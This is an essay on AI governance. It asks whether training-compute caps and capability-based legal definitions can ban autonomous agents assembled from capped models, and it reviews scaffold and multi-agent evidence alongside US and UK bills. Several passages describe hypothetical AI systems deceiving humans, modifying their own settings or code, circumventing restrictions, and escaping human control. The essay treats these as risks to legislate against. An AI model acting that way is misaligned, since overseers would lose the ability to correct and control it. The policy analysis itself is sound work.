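# Whether capability-based definitions can prohibit AI agents assembled from capped models

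## What would the ban cover, and why are assembled agents a problem for it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Some researchers want governments to stop its development. One way to do that combines two rules. The first caps the computing power used to train an AI model. The second forbids, or makes very costly, any AI that acts on its own, across many fields, at or above the level of a human expert. But someone might use ordinary software to join several models that are each within the cap, and end up with the kind of AI the second rule is meant to prevent. A law could try to close that gap by defining the forbidden AI by what it can do, but such a definition might not work.

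### The same model, with and without a loop

An AI model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted to turn inputs into useful outputs. It can't do anything until software runs it. Suppose a programmer asks a language model how to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The model produces text, perhaps including a draft diagram, but doesn't change any files.

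The same model can also run inside Codex CLI, a coding program from OpenAI that runs on the programmer's own machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for much the same request. Codex sends the model the request and a list of tools, one of which runs commands on the computer. The model first outputs a request to run a command that prints the current README. Codex runs the command, appends the result to the text so far, and queries the model again. The next output may be another command, such as one that edits the file. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds. If the text grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The loop stops when the model produces a plain message for the user instead of a tool request, and by then the file on the disk has changed.

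The weights are the same in both cases, but the ordinary software around them, the scaffold (Bolin calls it the "harness"), is different. A system is one or more models together with the software, tools, memory and permissions that put them to use. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human input.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and found the boundary between model and system often ambiguous. They propose counting only the trained parameters and their architecture as the model. The system also includes an interface to some environment and the configuration that connects the parts. By their definitions, the capacity to act belongs to the system, and agents are always systems. The same distinction arises in AI testing.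 SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, ranks whole systems on its full leaderboard, but when it compares models it runs them all in the same minimal loop.

Codex's code is open, and the address of the model is a setting, so a user can connect the scaffold to any model whose server follows the same interface. Another setting, the approval mode, determines when Codex has to ask before it runs a command, so the system's autonomy depends partly on a setting the user can change.

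### Aguirre's plan

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is one of the more detailed plans for stopping AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, defines AGI by its autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Many existing AI systems have one or two of these properties. Self-driving cars are autonomous and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent, but both are narrow. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as general but not strongly autonomous or strongly intelligent. He thinks the danger is most acute when all three properties are high at once, because that combination makes humans effective and would allow machines to replace them wholesale.

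The ban would allow AI that lacks at least one of the three properties, with more supervision for AI that has two of them than for AI that has one. Aguirre calls the permitted kind "Tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use, such as a capable system that answers questions but takes no actions.

The plan relies on two caps on computation. Training may use at most 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), which is about fifty times the estimate for GPT-4 and more than any developer had used as of March 2025. Running an AI may use at most 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, very roughly, with a thousand H100s, a common AI chip at the time, so the running cap is roughly 100,000 H100s. Such caps are appealing because officials can count computation and only a handful of companies make the hardware.

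Aguirre's training cap also applies to the combined training of all the models behind an output, which makes it stricter than a cap on each model. An appendix defines the total as every computation that could have changed the output, including the training of every network involved. If a small model learned from a larger one's outputs, its total includes the larger model's total. Even so, four different models of GPT-4's size come to about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the cap, and a thousand copies of one model add only one training run to the total.

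For AI in the triple intersection, the plan adds strict, joint and several liability. "Strict" means that developers are liable for harm even if nobody can show they were careless. "Joint and several" means that all the responsible parties are liable and must settle their shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer can qualify for a safe harbour, and face only ordinary, fault-based liability, by showing that the system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that its computation falls below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps.

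Taken literally, this plan bans only what exceeds a cap. Aguirre sorts AI into five tiers and prohibits the top one, which contains any model over either limit. In the tier below, for AI strong in all three properties, developers need a government's approval of a safety plan before training and a demanding safety case before release. Aguirre hopes that companies facing such liability will not build AGI until they can make it trustworthy. But in the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre insists that the gate to full AGI at the triple intersection must stay closed, and elsewhere endorses *A Narrow Path*, a proposal that relies on categorical prohibitions. A legislature that wanted to close the gate by statute would have to define the triple intersection in law.

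### Ways to write a prohibition

A legislature can base a prohibition on what went into a system, what the system can do, what someone does with it, or what happens as a result. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing rules into the last three categories and points out that the choice determines when anyone can enforce the rule.

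| Prohibition by | Example | When officials can catch a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Aguirre's cap: no training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Before or during training, by counting computation |
| Capability | A ban on systems that can replicate themselves (an assessment framework in New South Wales sets limits on this) | Before release, by testing |
| Use | The EU's restriction on sorting people by biometric data to infer their political opinions | Once someone puts a system to that use |
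| Outcome | A hypothetical rule that no AI system may cause a death | After the harm |

Capability rules are rare so far, and most are not legally binding. Schwab and colleagues reviewed laws, bills and official guidance up to July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. They found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. Legislators have been more willing to adopt definitions based on inputs. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶. Both thresholds trigger duties rather than bans.

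### The assembly problem

The trouble with relying on a training cap fits into four steps.

1. A training cap limits models.
2. The properties that the ban is about, autonomy above all, belong to systems.
3. People can assemble a system from permitted models and a scaffold, with no large training run.
4. So a person can obey the cap to the letter and still own an agent that is autonomous, general and capable.

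The second step is open to challenge. Schwab and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that dangerous capabilities arise when a developer trains a model and then pass to every system built on it. If that were always true, a cap on training would also cap all of those systems. Their view is probably right about much of what a model knows, but it fits autonomy badly. In the README example, the model could change a file only once the loop was in place. Aguirre's own forecast is also at odds with their view. It gives a 90% chance that human-level agency will come from combining current models with known techniques, and 5% that it will come from scale alone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026 paper) cites a test by Yin and colleagues on 750 tasks in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did. The test offers some support for the second step, but only indirectly, because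 it measured safe behaviour rather than capability.

For the third step, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report that no single agent in a group can produce. A coordinating agent sends one agent to search for news and company filings, a second to pull the figures out of those filings, and a third to run code that analyses the trends. The coordinator then writes up the results. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, suggest that general intelligence might first arrive in this form, as a "patchwork AGI" spread over many limited agents. They argue for this but do not test it, so how much assembly adds in practice is still an empirical question. They also think the change could come suddenly, with the arrival of a better program for dividing up the work. That would be a problem for any cap, because the last missing part would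 be a piece of software whose own training computation could be zero.

The running cap, another part of Aguirre's plan, might block a very large assembled agent. Aguirre estimates that a GPT-4-class model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a human, so an agent could combine at least ten thousand of them under the cap. Heavy reasoning takes far more compute. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model needs around 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve abstract puzzles at human speed, but an assembler willing to wait can stay under the cap by running the agent more slowly.

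The liability rule has the same gap. If the safe harbour for low computation were set at 10²⁶ FLOP of training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, exactly a tenth of the caps, the four GPT-4-sized models above would fit inside it at any ordinary running speed, however autonomous, general and capable the combination was. A note in *How to not build AGI* also limits strict liability to those who create, provide or host models and exempts end users. Someone who downloads four models and joins them at home could plausibly count as either a creator or an end user.

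The law also cannot simply forbid people to combine models, because *Engineering the future* recommends composite systems, in which no component comes close to AGI and only the whole is both general and highly capable, under strict human control. The recommended composite and the forbidden one may contain the same parts. They differ in human oversight, which a user can relax in a program like Codex by changing the approval mode. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily turn autonomous. The plan's definitions try to allow for this. Strong autonomy includes AI that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks, and a system counts as passive only if it would stay passive under modest modification. Yet Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, while remarking elsewhere that wrappers can make language models into agents.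 These statements can be read as putting GPT-4, the best-known model of its day, on either side of Aguirre's own test, and a defendant's lawyer could easily exploit that ambiguity.

Aguirre calls limits on computation a somewhat blunt tool and expects that better algorithms may eventually make them largely irrelevant, so that a regime based on risk or capability would have to replace them. Assembling agents from capped models creates that need sooner. Training computation doesn't distinguish the forbidden agent from its lawful parts, and rules about use or outcome apply only once the agent exists and is operating. A ban on the assembled agent therefore has to describe what the agent can do.

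Such a description faces four difficulties. First, courts would have to decide whether words like "highly autonomous" cover a particular collection of downloaded files and scripts, and in criminal cases they resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused. Second, someone would have to measure autonomy and generality well enough to prove them in court, and there is no existing threshold to use. Third, software, unlike chips, costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, so one working assembly can become many. Fourth, the assembler may be a single person at home, whose work would go unnoticed under a regime built around a few chip companies and large data centres.

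## How much can assembly add to a capped model?

People can get more capability from a trained model without another large training run. They can put it in a loop with tools and memory, let it reason for longer, have it try many times and check the results, divide the work among several agents, or train it a little more.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such techniques on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. A gain of 5 would make a model trained at Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the task measured, but gains vary by task. They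 ran no experiments of their own, but newer experiments hold the model fixed and change what surrounds it.

### Loops, tools and memory

As the README example showed, a loop with tools lets a model act at all. It is less obvious what a better loop adds to a basic one.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three coding scaffolds. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else, while Claude Code and OpenCode add file tools, long instructions and automatic shortening of the history. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, changing the scaffold flipped the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same model in the same scaffold, to measure chance variation, also flipped 13%. Changing the model flipped 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks across the scaffolds, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B,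 a small open-weight model, passed 10 to 15. For coding, the simplest scaffold therefore seems to provide nearly all the benefit that a scaffold can.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much bigger differences. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands scaffold but only 30% in the PI scaffold, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Judging by the logs, a lot seems to depend on how a scaffold handles errors. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so when a command hangs, the model gets no further input and the run stalls. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failed actions, which hurt the results of a model that often repeated the same malformed request.

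So a badly matched scaffold can waste much of a model's ability, but the same data contain little evidence that a good scaffold can create ability the model lacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed below 10% on these tasks in all four scaffolds that Li and colleagues tried with it, while GPT-6 Astra never fell below 49%.

Some of the large scaffold effects in the literature also partly reflect how well the scaffolds were connected to the benchmark. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. But Liu and Han point out that one scaffold in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so part of the 27.4 points comes from differences in connection quality.

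Memory software helps most when the model can take in little text at once. In one test that Liu and Han cite, it nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could take in only 20,000 tokens (word fragments). Stronger models may need less help of any kind. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, GPT-4o's coding scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The trend isn't settled, because in *Harness-Bench* (2026) weaker models varied more across scaffolds on one measure of success but not on another.

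### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Some of the largest gains without any change to the weights come from mathematics. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query, and that it nearly always ran out before finishing an Olympiad problem. A second query, asking the model to improve its draft, gave it another 32,768 tokens. They then prompted the same model to check the draft and list its errors, prompted it again to correct them, and repeated the cycle. The pipeline accepted a proof only if it passed five separate checks.

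With this pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In an earlier outside evaluation, each model wrote 32 solutions and picked its best, and the scores ranged from 21% to 38%. The models could evidently produce much better proofs than their first drafts.

A year later, an NVIDIA team reached the limits of the method. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model. The system made 384 initial attempts at each problem, accepted a proof only if it passed all 16 automatic checks, and otherwise revised the best drafts for up to eight rounds. At the 2026 Olympiad it scored 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required.

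All four of its fully correct proofs were ready within 76 minutes. The other two proofs, which earned one point each and lifted the total past the gold threshold, were ready within 100 minutes. The search then plateaued, with hours of the contest left. More attempts also added little on 30 practice problems, where doubling one version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 13 to 14. All three versions checked one practice proof eight times each and passed it every time, although a simple counterexample refutes it. More attempts can't fix an error that every checker misses, and many kinds of work are harder to check than a proof.

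Aguirre's cap on running speed wouldn't have stopped this system. The contest run used about 4,800 chip-hours over two sessions of four and a half hours, or about 530 chips at a time. These chips are newer and faster than H100s, but the cap allows roughly 100,000 H100s.

### Several agents

Extra agents can help a great deal or do serious damage. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents under a coordinator, agents debating as equals, and a coordinated team whose members also talk to each other. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with the same tools and prompts and a matched limit on the total number of steps. These are the average success rates for three of the six benchmarks:

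| Task | One agent | Team under a coordinator | Agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, so there is little work to divide. A single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and moving the materials. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

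Across all the benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This figure is rough, since their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. If it holds, teams add least to models already close to expert level, where the ban matters most.

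Many reports of successful teams also make an unfair comparison, because the single model gets only one try. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model also got several tries. In data from one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a majority vote over five answers was right 74.7% of the time. Debate among the five agents then lowered accuracy to 71.5%, so voting accounted for the whole gain.

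*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that team members write on the basis of *C*. Information theory guarantees that I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising *C* can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent that makes perfect use of *C* will therefore do at least as well as a team that relies on the messages. In the paper's tests on questions that require chaining several facts together, single agents matched or beat five team designs with the same reasoning budget, except when the budget was too small for any real reasoning.

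A team could still outperform a single agent in two situations that the theorem doesn't cover. Real models lose track of long or noisy material, so a team that filters it may do better. The theorem also assumes that one agent could see all the evidence, which isn't true if the members of a network have access to different databases. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent a different part of the evidence, the debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four options.

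Combining many weak models also can't easily replace a strong one. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), adding copies of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently failed to improve performance.

### Light further training

Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples, typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to Davidson and colleagues. Moshkov and colleagues fine-tuned one of their three versions on worked proofs and corrections, and trained another by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. With the full search procedure, the original model scored 162 of 210 points on the practice problems, the fine-tuned one 165 and the reinforcement-trained one 180. Together, the three scored 188 but used more computation.

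The two specialists also solved partly different sets of problems. Their first-round attempts together produced accepted proofs for 18 problems, including seven solved only by the reinforcement-trained version and five only by the fine-tuned one. Unlike in most of the team experiments, using different models helped more here than making repeated attempts with the same one.

Such gains can depend on the scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Aguirre's way of counting would also cover some of this training, because the worked proofs came from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the fine-tuned Nemotron's total would have to include DeepSeek's.

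### A network of narrow agents, or a ceiling set by the model

Tomašev and colleagues think assembly could make a system general as well as better at particular tasks. Their case for a patchwork AGI rests on specialisation. A scaffold built for one field tends to make an agent better there and worse elsewhere, and buyers prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive general model. Shared communication protocols let the specialists find each other and trade work, so a network can get around the limited memory, training data and tools of any one member. People might do some of the narrow jobs, as long as the software set the goals.

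Tomašev and colleagues would recognise such an AGI when the network routinely completed tasks that no member could do alone, across enough fields to count as general. They admit that it might emerge gradually, with no clear moment of arrival. That would be a problem for a criminal court, which has to decide whether the banned system existed on a particular date.

The opposing view is that the base model sets the ceiling. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), twelve models in the same scaffold scored between 4.3% and 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points. With the model fixed, the spread was 4.9 points across five scaffolds for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 across three for Claude Opus 4.7. Most failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which a better scaffold does little to fix. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pooled results from many benchmarks and found that the range of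 model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of scaffold effects.

The ceiling view currently has better evidence, but that evidence covers existing scaffolds and mostly single agents. Kim's experiments used teams of general-purpose models, so they don't test a large network of specialists either. The financial results and the two Nemotron specialists show that combining models can help within one field. None of these studies has shown a set of narrow agents becoming general.

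The ceiling view also barely addresses autonomy. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of legal definitions, points out that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older one running in a loop with permission to change a database has a lot. Assembly can supply most of the autonomy in Aguirre's three-part definition and some of the intelligence, especially where software can check the work. The third property, generality, still seems to come mainly from the model.

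A training cap would nearly suffice if assembly added little autonomy, generality or expertise. But assembly adds so much autonomy that the cap has to work by limiting generality or expertise. It must be low enough that even the best capped model, in the best available scaffold, is not both general and expert. If the cap is any higher, the law needs a separate rule for systems. A legislature that relied on tests of models without scaffolds would set the cap too high.

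### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Even a well-chosen cap would become outdated, because better training methods get more ability out of the same computation. Watson warns in *Beyond Compute* that computation thresholds can therefore give a false sense of security. Coding scores roughly illustrate the change. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved at most 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified in the scaffolds that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists. In 2026, the small Qwen model that Liu and Han ran on their own servers solved roughly two-thirds of a nearly identical set of tasks. The comparison is loose, because neither source reports training computation and the Qwen model may have learned from the outputs of larger models.

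Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a model trained at the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would match one that would take 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. A scaffold worth another factor of 5 would raise that to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, forty times the cap, without anyone breaking the law. The two factors may not fully multiply, since newer models seem to gain less from elaborate scaffolds, but both would make a capped model more capable.

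Lowering the cap every year to keep up would let a legislature restrict new models, but not the ones people have already downloaded. People could go on improving those models with new scaffolds and light training. Only a rule about systems, or about the computation used to run them, could cover those models.

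## How do current bills and draft treaties define the AI they would ban?

Legislators in the United States and Britain have begun to propose rules for AI systems. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, attributes the bills to growing fear that powerful AI will escape human control. Most of the proposals target artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI well beyond human ability, whereas Aguirre's plan addresses AI at the level of a human expert. A ban limited to superintelligence could therefore miss some assembled agents that match human experts.

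Applying the texts to one hypothetical agent makes them easier to compare. Suppose a hobbyist downloads three different open-weight models, each trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, joins them with an open scaffold such as Codex, turns off the approval prompts and leaves the agent running for days. Suppose also that the agent does most kinds of office work about as well as a human expert, which is beyond anything the experiments on assembly have shown. Several of the rules start to apply at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Each model took half that amount to train, and the three together took one and a half times that amount.

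### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September 2026 with a one-page summary, and introduced the full text, S. 5493, on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

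The definition seems to have narrowed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two alternative tests for superintelligence, one based on performance and the other on the power to disempower humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes both tests as they appear in the introduced bill.

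| | Summary of 3 September | Introduced bill, as Stan describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance test | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |
| Disempowerment test | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
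| Systems that fall just short | Includes a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the performance | No mention |

Cappelletti also writes "exceeds", as does Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), so the omission of "match" is probably more than loose paraphrase. The omission matters a great deal to the hobbyist because an agent that matches experts would be superintelligence under the summary but not under the reported wording, at least if the comparison is with experts. If the comparison is with an average person, the same agent would easily exceed human performance, because the average person is not an expert in law, accounting or chemistry. None of the descriptions specifies which humans the bill uses for comparison.

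The phrase about easy modification is a conversion clause, which extends a ban to things that can easily be turned into the banned thing. No news report of the introduced bill mentions it. Without such a clause, the performance test applies only once the agent works, so a hobbyist with three models and a scaffold stored unconnected on a disk has nothing that meets it. The clause might make those files count already. But if connecting a scaffold is an "easy modification", then any model that would pass the test inside a good scaffold itself counts as superintelligence, and everyone with a copy is in breach, including people who only use it to answer questions. The summary's wording would also allow a defendant to argue that joining three models creates a new system rather than modifying an old one.

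The bill has a second prohibition, and it covers far more. Del Schlangen, in a November 2026 article for the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic": any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, and deployment includes use inside a company. (Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign for the new regulator to watch for.)

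The hobbyist's agent can probably modify itself as soon as the loop starts. An agent that can edit a README can usually also edit the scaffold's settings or source code, whereas a model alone can't. The ban on self-modification therefore fits assembled agents well, and nothing in these accounts limits it to systems above some amount of training. But it fits an ordinary coding assistant equally well. Because the ban uses the word "possess", the programmer who installed the assistant would be in breach, along with the company that made it.

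The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. According to Stan, the pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, every company that makes or sells such systems would need a charter from the department.

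It's unclear how to apply that number to an assembled agent. None of the hobbyist's three models reaches 10²⁵ training operations, but their combined total does, and nobody trained the agent as a whole. Aguirre's appendix on counting computation would add the three training runs together. If the bill has no such rule, a court would have to decide what "trained on" means for an agent made of separately trained models.

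According to the summary, the penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause and the prohibitions. A prosecutor could use this phrase against a company that split its work among several models just under 10²⁵ to escape the pause, but probably not against the hobbyist, who only downloaded whatever was available.

Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. Recklessness is enough for a criminal conviction, as Reason points out. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk. A hobbyist who knew that the combination might show one of the six traits and built it anyway could therefore be guilty without having wanted the trait.

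### Does the bill ban AI that people already use?

Reason's main objection is that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill already covers today's models. When Sanders and Casar announced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. The article also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also uses the word "automate" without a qualifier. It mentions "recursive self-improvement" (AI building better AI in repeated rounds) only once and does not define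 it.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. This answers critics of the pause, which has a computation threshold, but not Reason's objection, which concerns the precursor ban.

Supporters have a better reply, which is that the sponsors described those abilities as the danger, so a ban that covers what the leading laboratories are doing now is working as intended. In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). This reply is a fair defence of the rule on automated research, but a much weaker one of the rules on deception and self-modification. Read literally, those rules cover a chatbot that can bluff in poker or a coding assistant that can rewrite its own settings, and it is hard to believe that the sponsors want to imprison people for having either.

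Officials might deal with such cases by having developers remove the trait. According to the summary, the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", and the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders repeats this. But a developer who is removing a dangerous capability possesses a system that has it, so a flat ban on possession would criminalize this work unless the bill contains an exception. Casar has since floated a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. Such a bill would be easier to defend against Reason's objection, and it would not cover the hobbyist's office-work agent unless the agent did AI research.

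Better drafting wouldn't satisfy every opponent. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, even for years, but rejects a permanent, unilateral ban.

### The British bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has taken up the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. This draft bill defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft makes no comparison with human performance.

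An "AI system" is any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. The definition does not depend on the number of models inside or the computation that went into them, so it clearly covers the hobbyist's agent. It is less clear whether the agent is *superintelligent*. An agent that is good at office work can't neutralise an army, but some of the definition's five verbs are easier to satisfy. A capable hacking agent that covers its tracks might be said to circumvent the police, and if it could also shut down a power grid, a prosecutor could argue that it is superintelligent.

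The draft deals with assembly much more effectively through its rules on "precursor skills". The Home Secretary would have to specify four of these by regulation: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system has it *independently*, meaning that any human involvement is nominal, is limited to providing resources or carrying out the system's directions, or otherwise falls short of meaningful control over the important steps.

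That condition makes the scaffold legally significant. Suppose a model writes code for breaking into a server, and a person chooses the target, runs the code and works out what to try next. The person controls the important steps, so the skill isn't independent. If the same model runs in a loop with a command line, it may be able to do the whole job unaided. The system would then have a precursor skill it lacked before, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

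The draft bill makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or to "facilitate" its development, which includes activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. An individual can be imprisoned for life, and a company can be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. So a person who builds a scaffold to make a model better at hacking could commit the bill's most serious offence, even if the result is nowhere near superintelligence. The court would only have to look at what the person was trying to improve, without having to classify the finished agent or a folder of unconnected parts.

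This approach also catches a lot of harmless work. For example, one precursor skill is acquiring money, which the draft defines as independently obtaining enough money, credit or revenue to acquire infrastructure, services or other resources. A hobbyist might build an agent that takes small freelance jobs online and pays its own server bill. Read literally, the draft counts that as an improvement in a precursor skill, so building the agent facilitates superintelligence. The main limit is the word "material". The draft explains it as what an expert would consider a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, but only for the section on safety precautions. The word is undefined in the offence that carries a life sentence.

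ControlAI's draft also defines recklessness broadly. The prosecution must show a substantial risk that the activity could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and that the accused ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. The draft presumes a substantial risk whenever someone's activities resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or had a material connection with one. Comparing the accused with a person of the same expertise would give an amateur some protection, but less to a professional engineer who built an identical agent.

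By contrast, the compulsory precautions have little to do with assembly. The Home Secretary would have to require developers to filter training data and to make sure that training and fine-tuning do not reward precursor skills, but someone who only downloads models and writes a scaffold does no training or fine-tuning.

Automated AI research and development is a separate offence, also with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It covers work aimed at enabling AI systems to do AI research to a substantial extent with "material autonomy". A system has such autonomy if it materially influences the objectives, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Suppose the hobbyist asks the agent to improve its own scaffold overnight. This is probably ordinary programming if the hobbyist reviews each design before the agent builds it,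 but it could be a crime without that review.

The draft has no clause on systems built by combining models. It requires the government to publish a yearly report covering, among other risks, the "emergence, aggregation or coalescence of capabilities", so the drafters had evidently considered abilities that come together from several sources, but they created no corresponding offence. The draft also bars inspectors from entering premises used wholly or mainly as a private dwelling, where the hobbyist works.

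### Texts that start with computation

The definition that best suits assembled agents is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill defines a superintelligence as AI that meets, or "can easily be modified" to meet, all three of its conditions. The AI can let a device or software work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad goals. It can also let a device or software match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and it has the potential to modify its own functions in ways that might escape human control.

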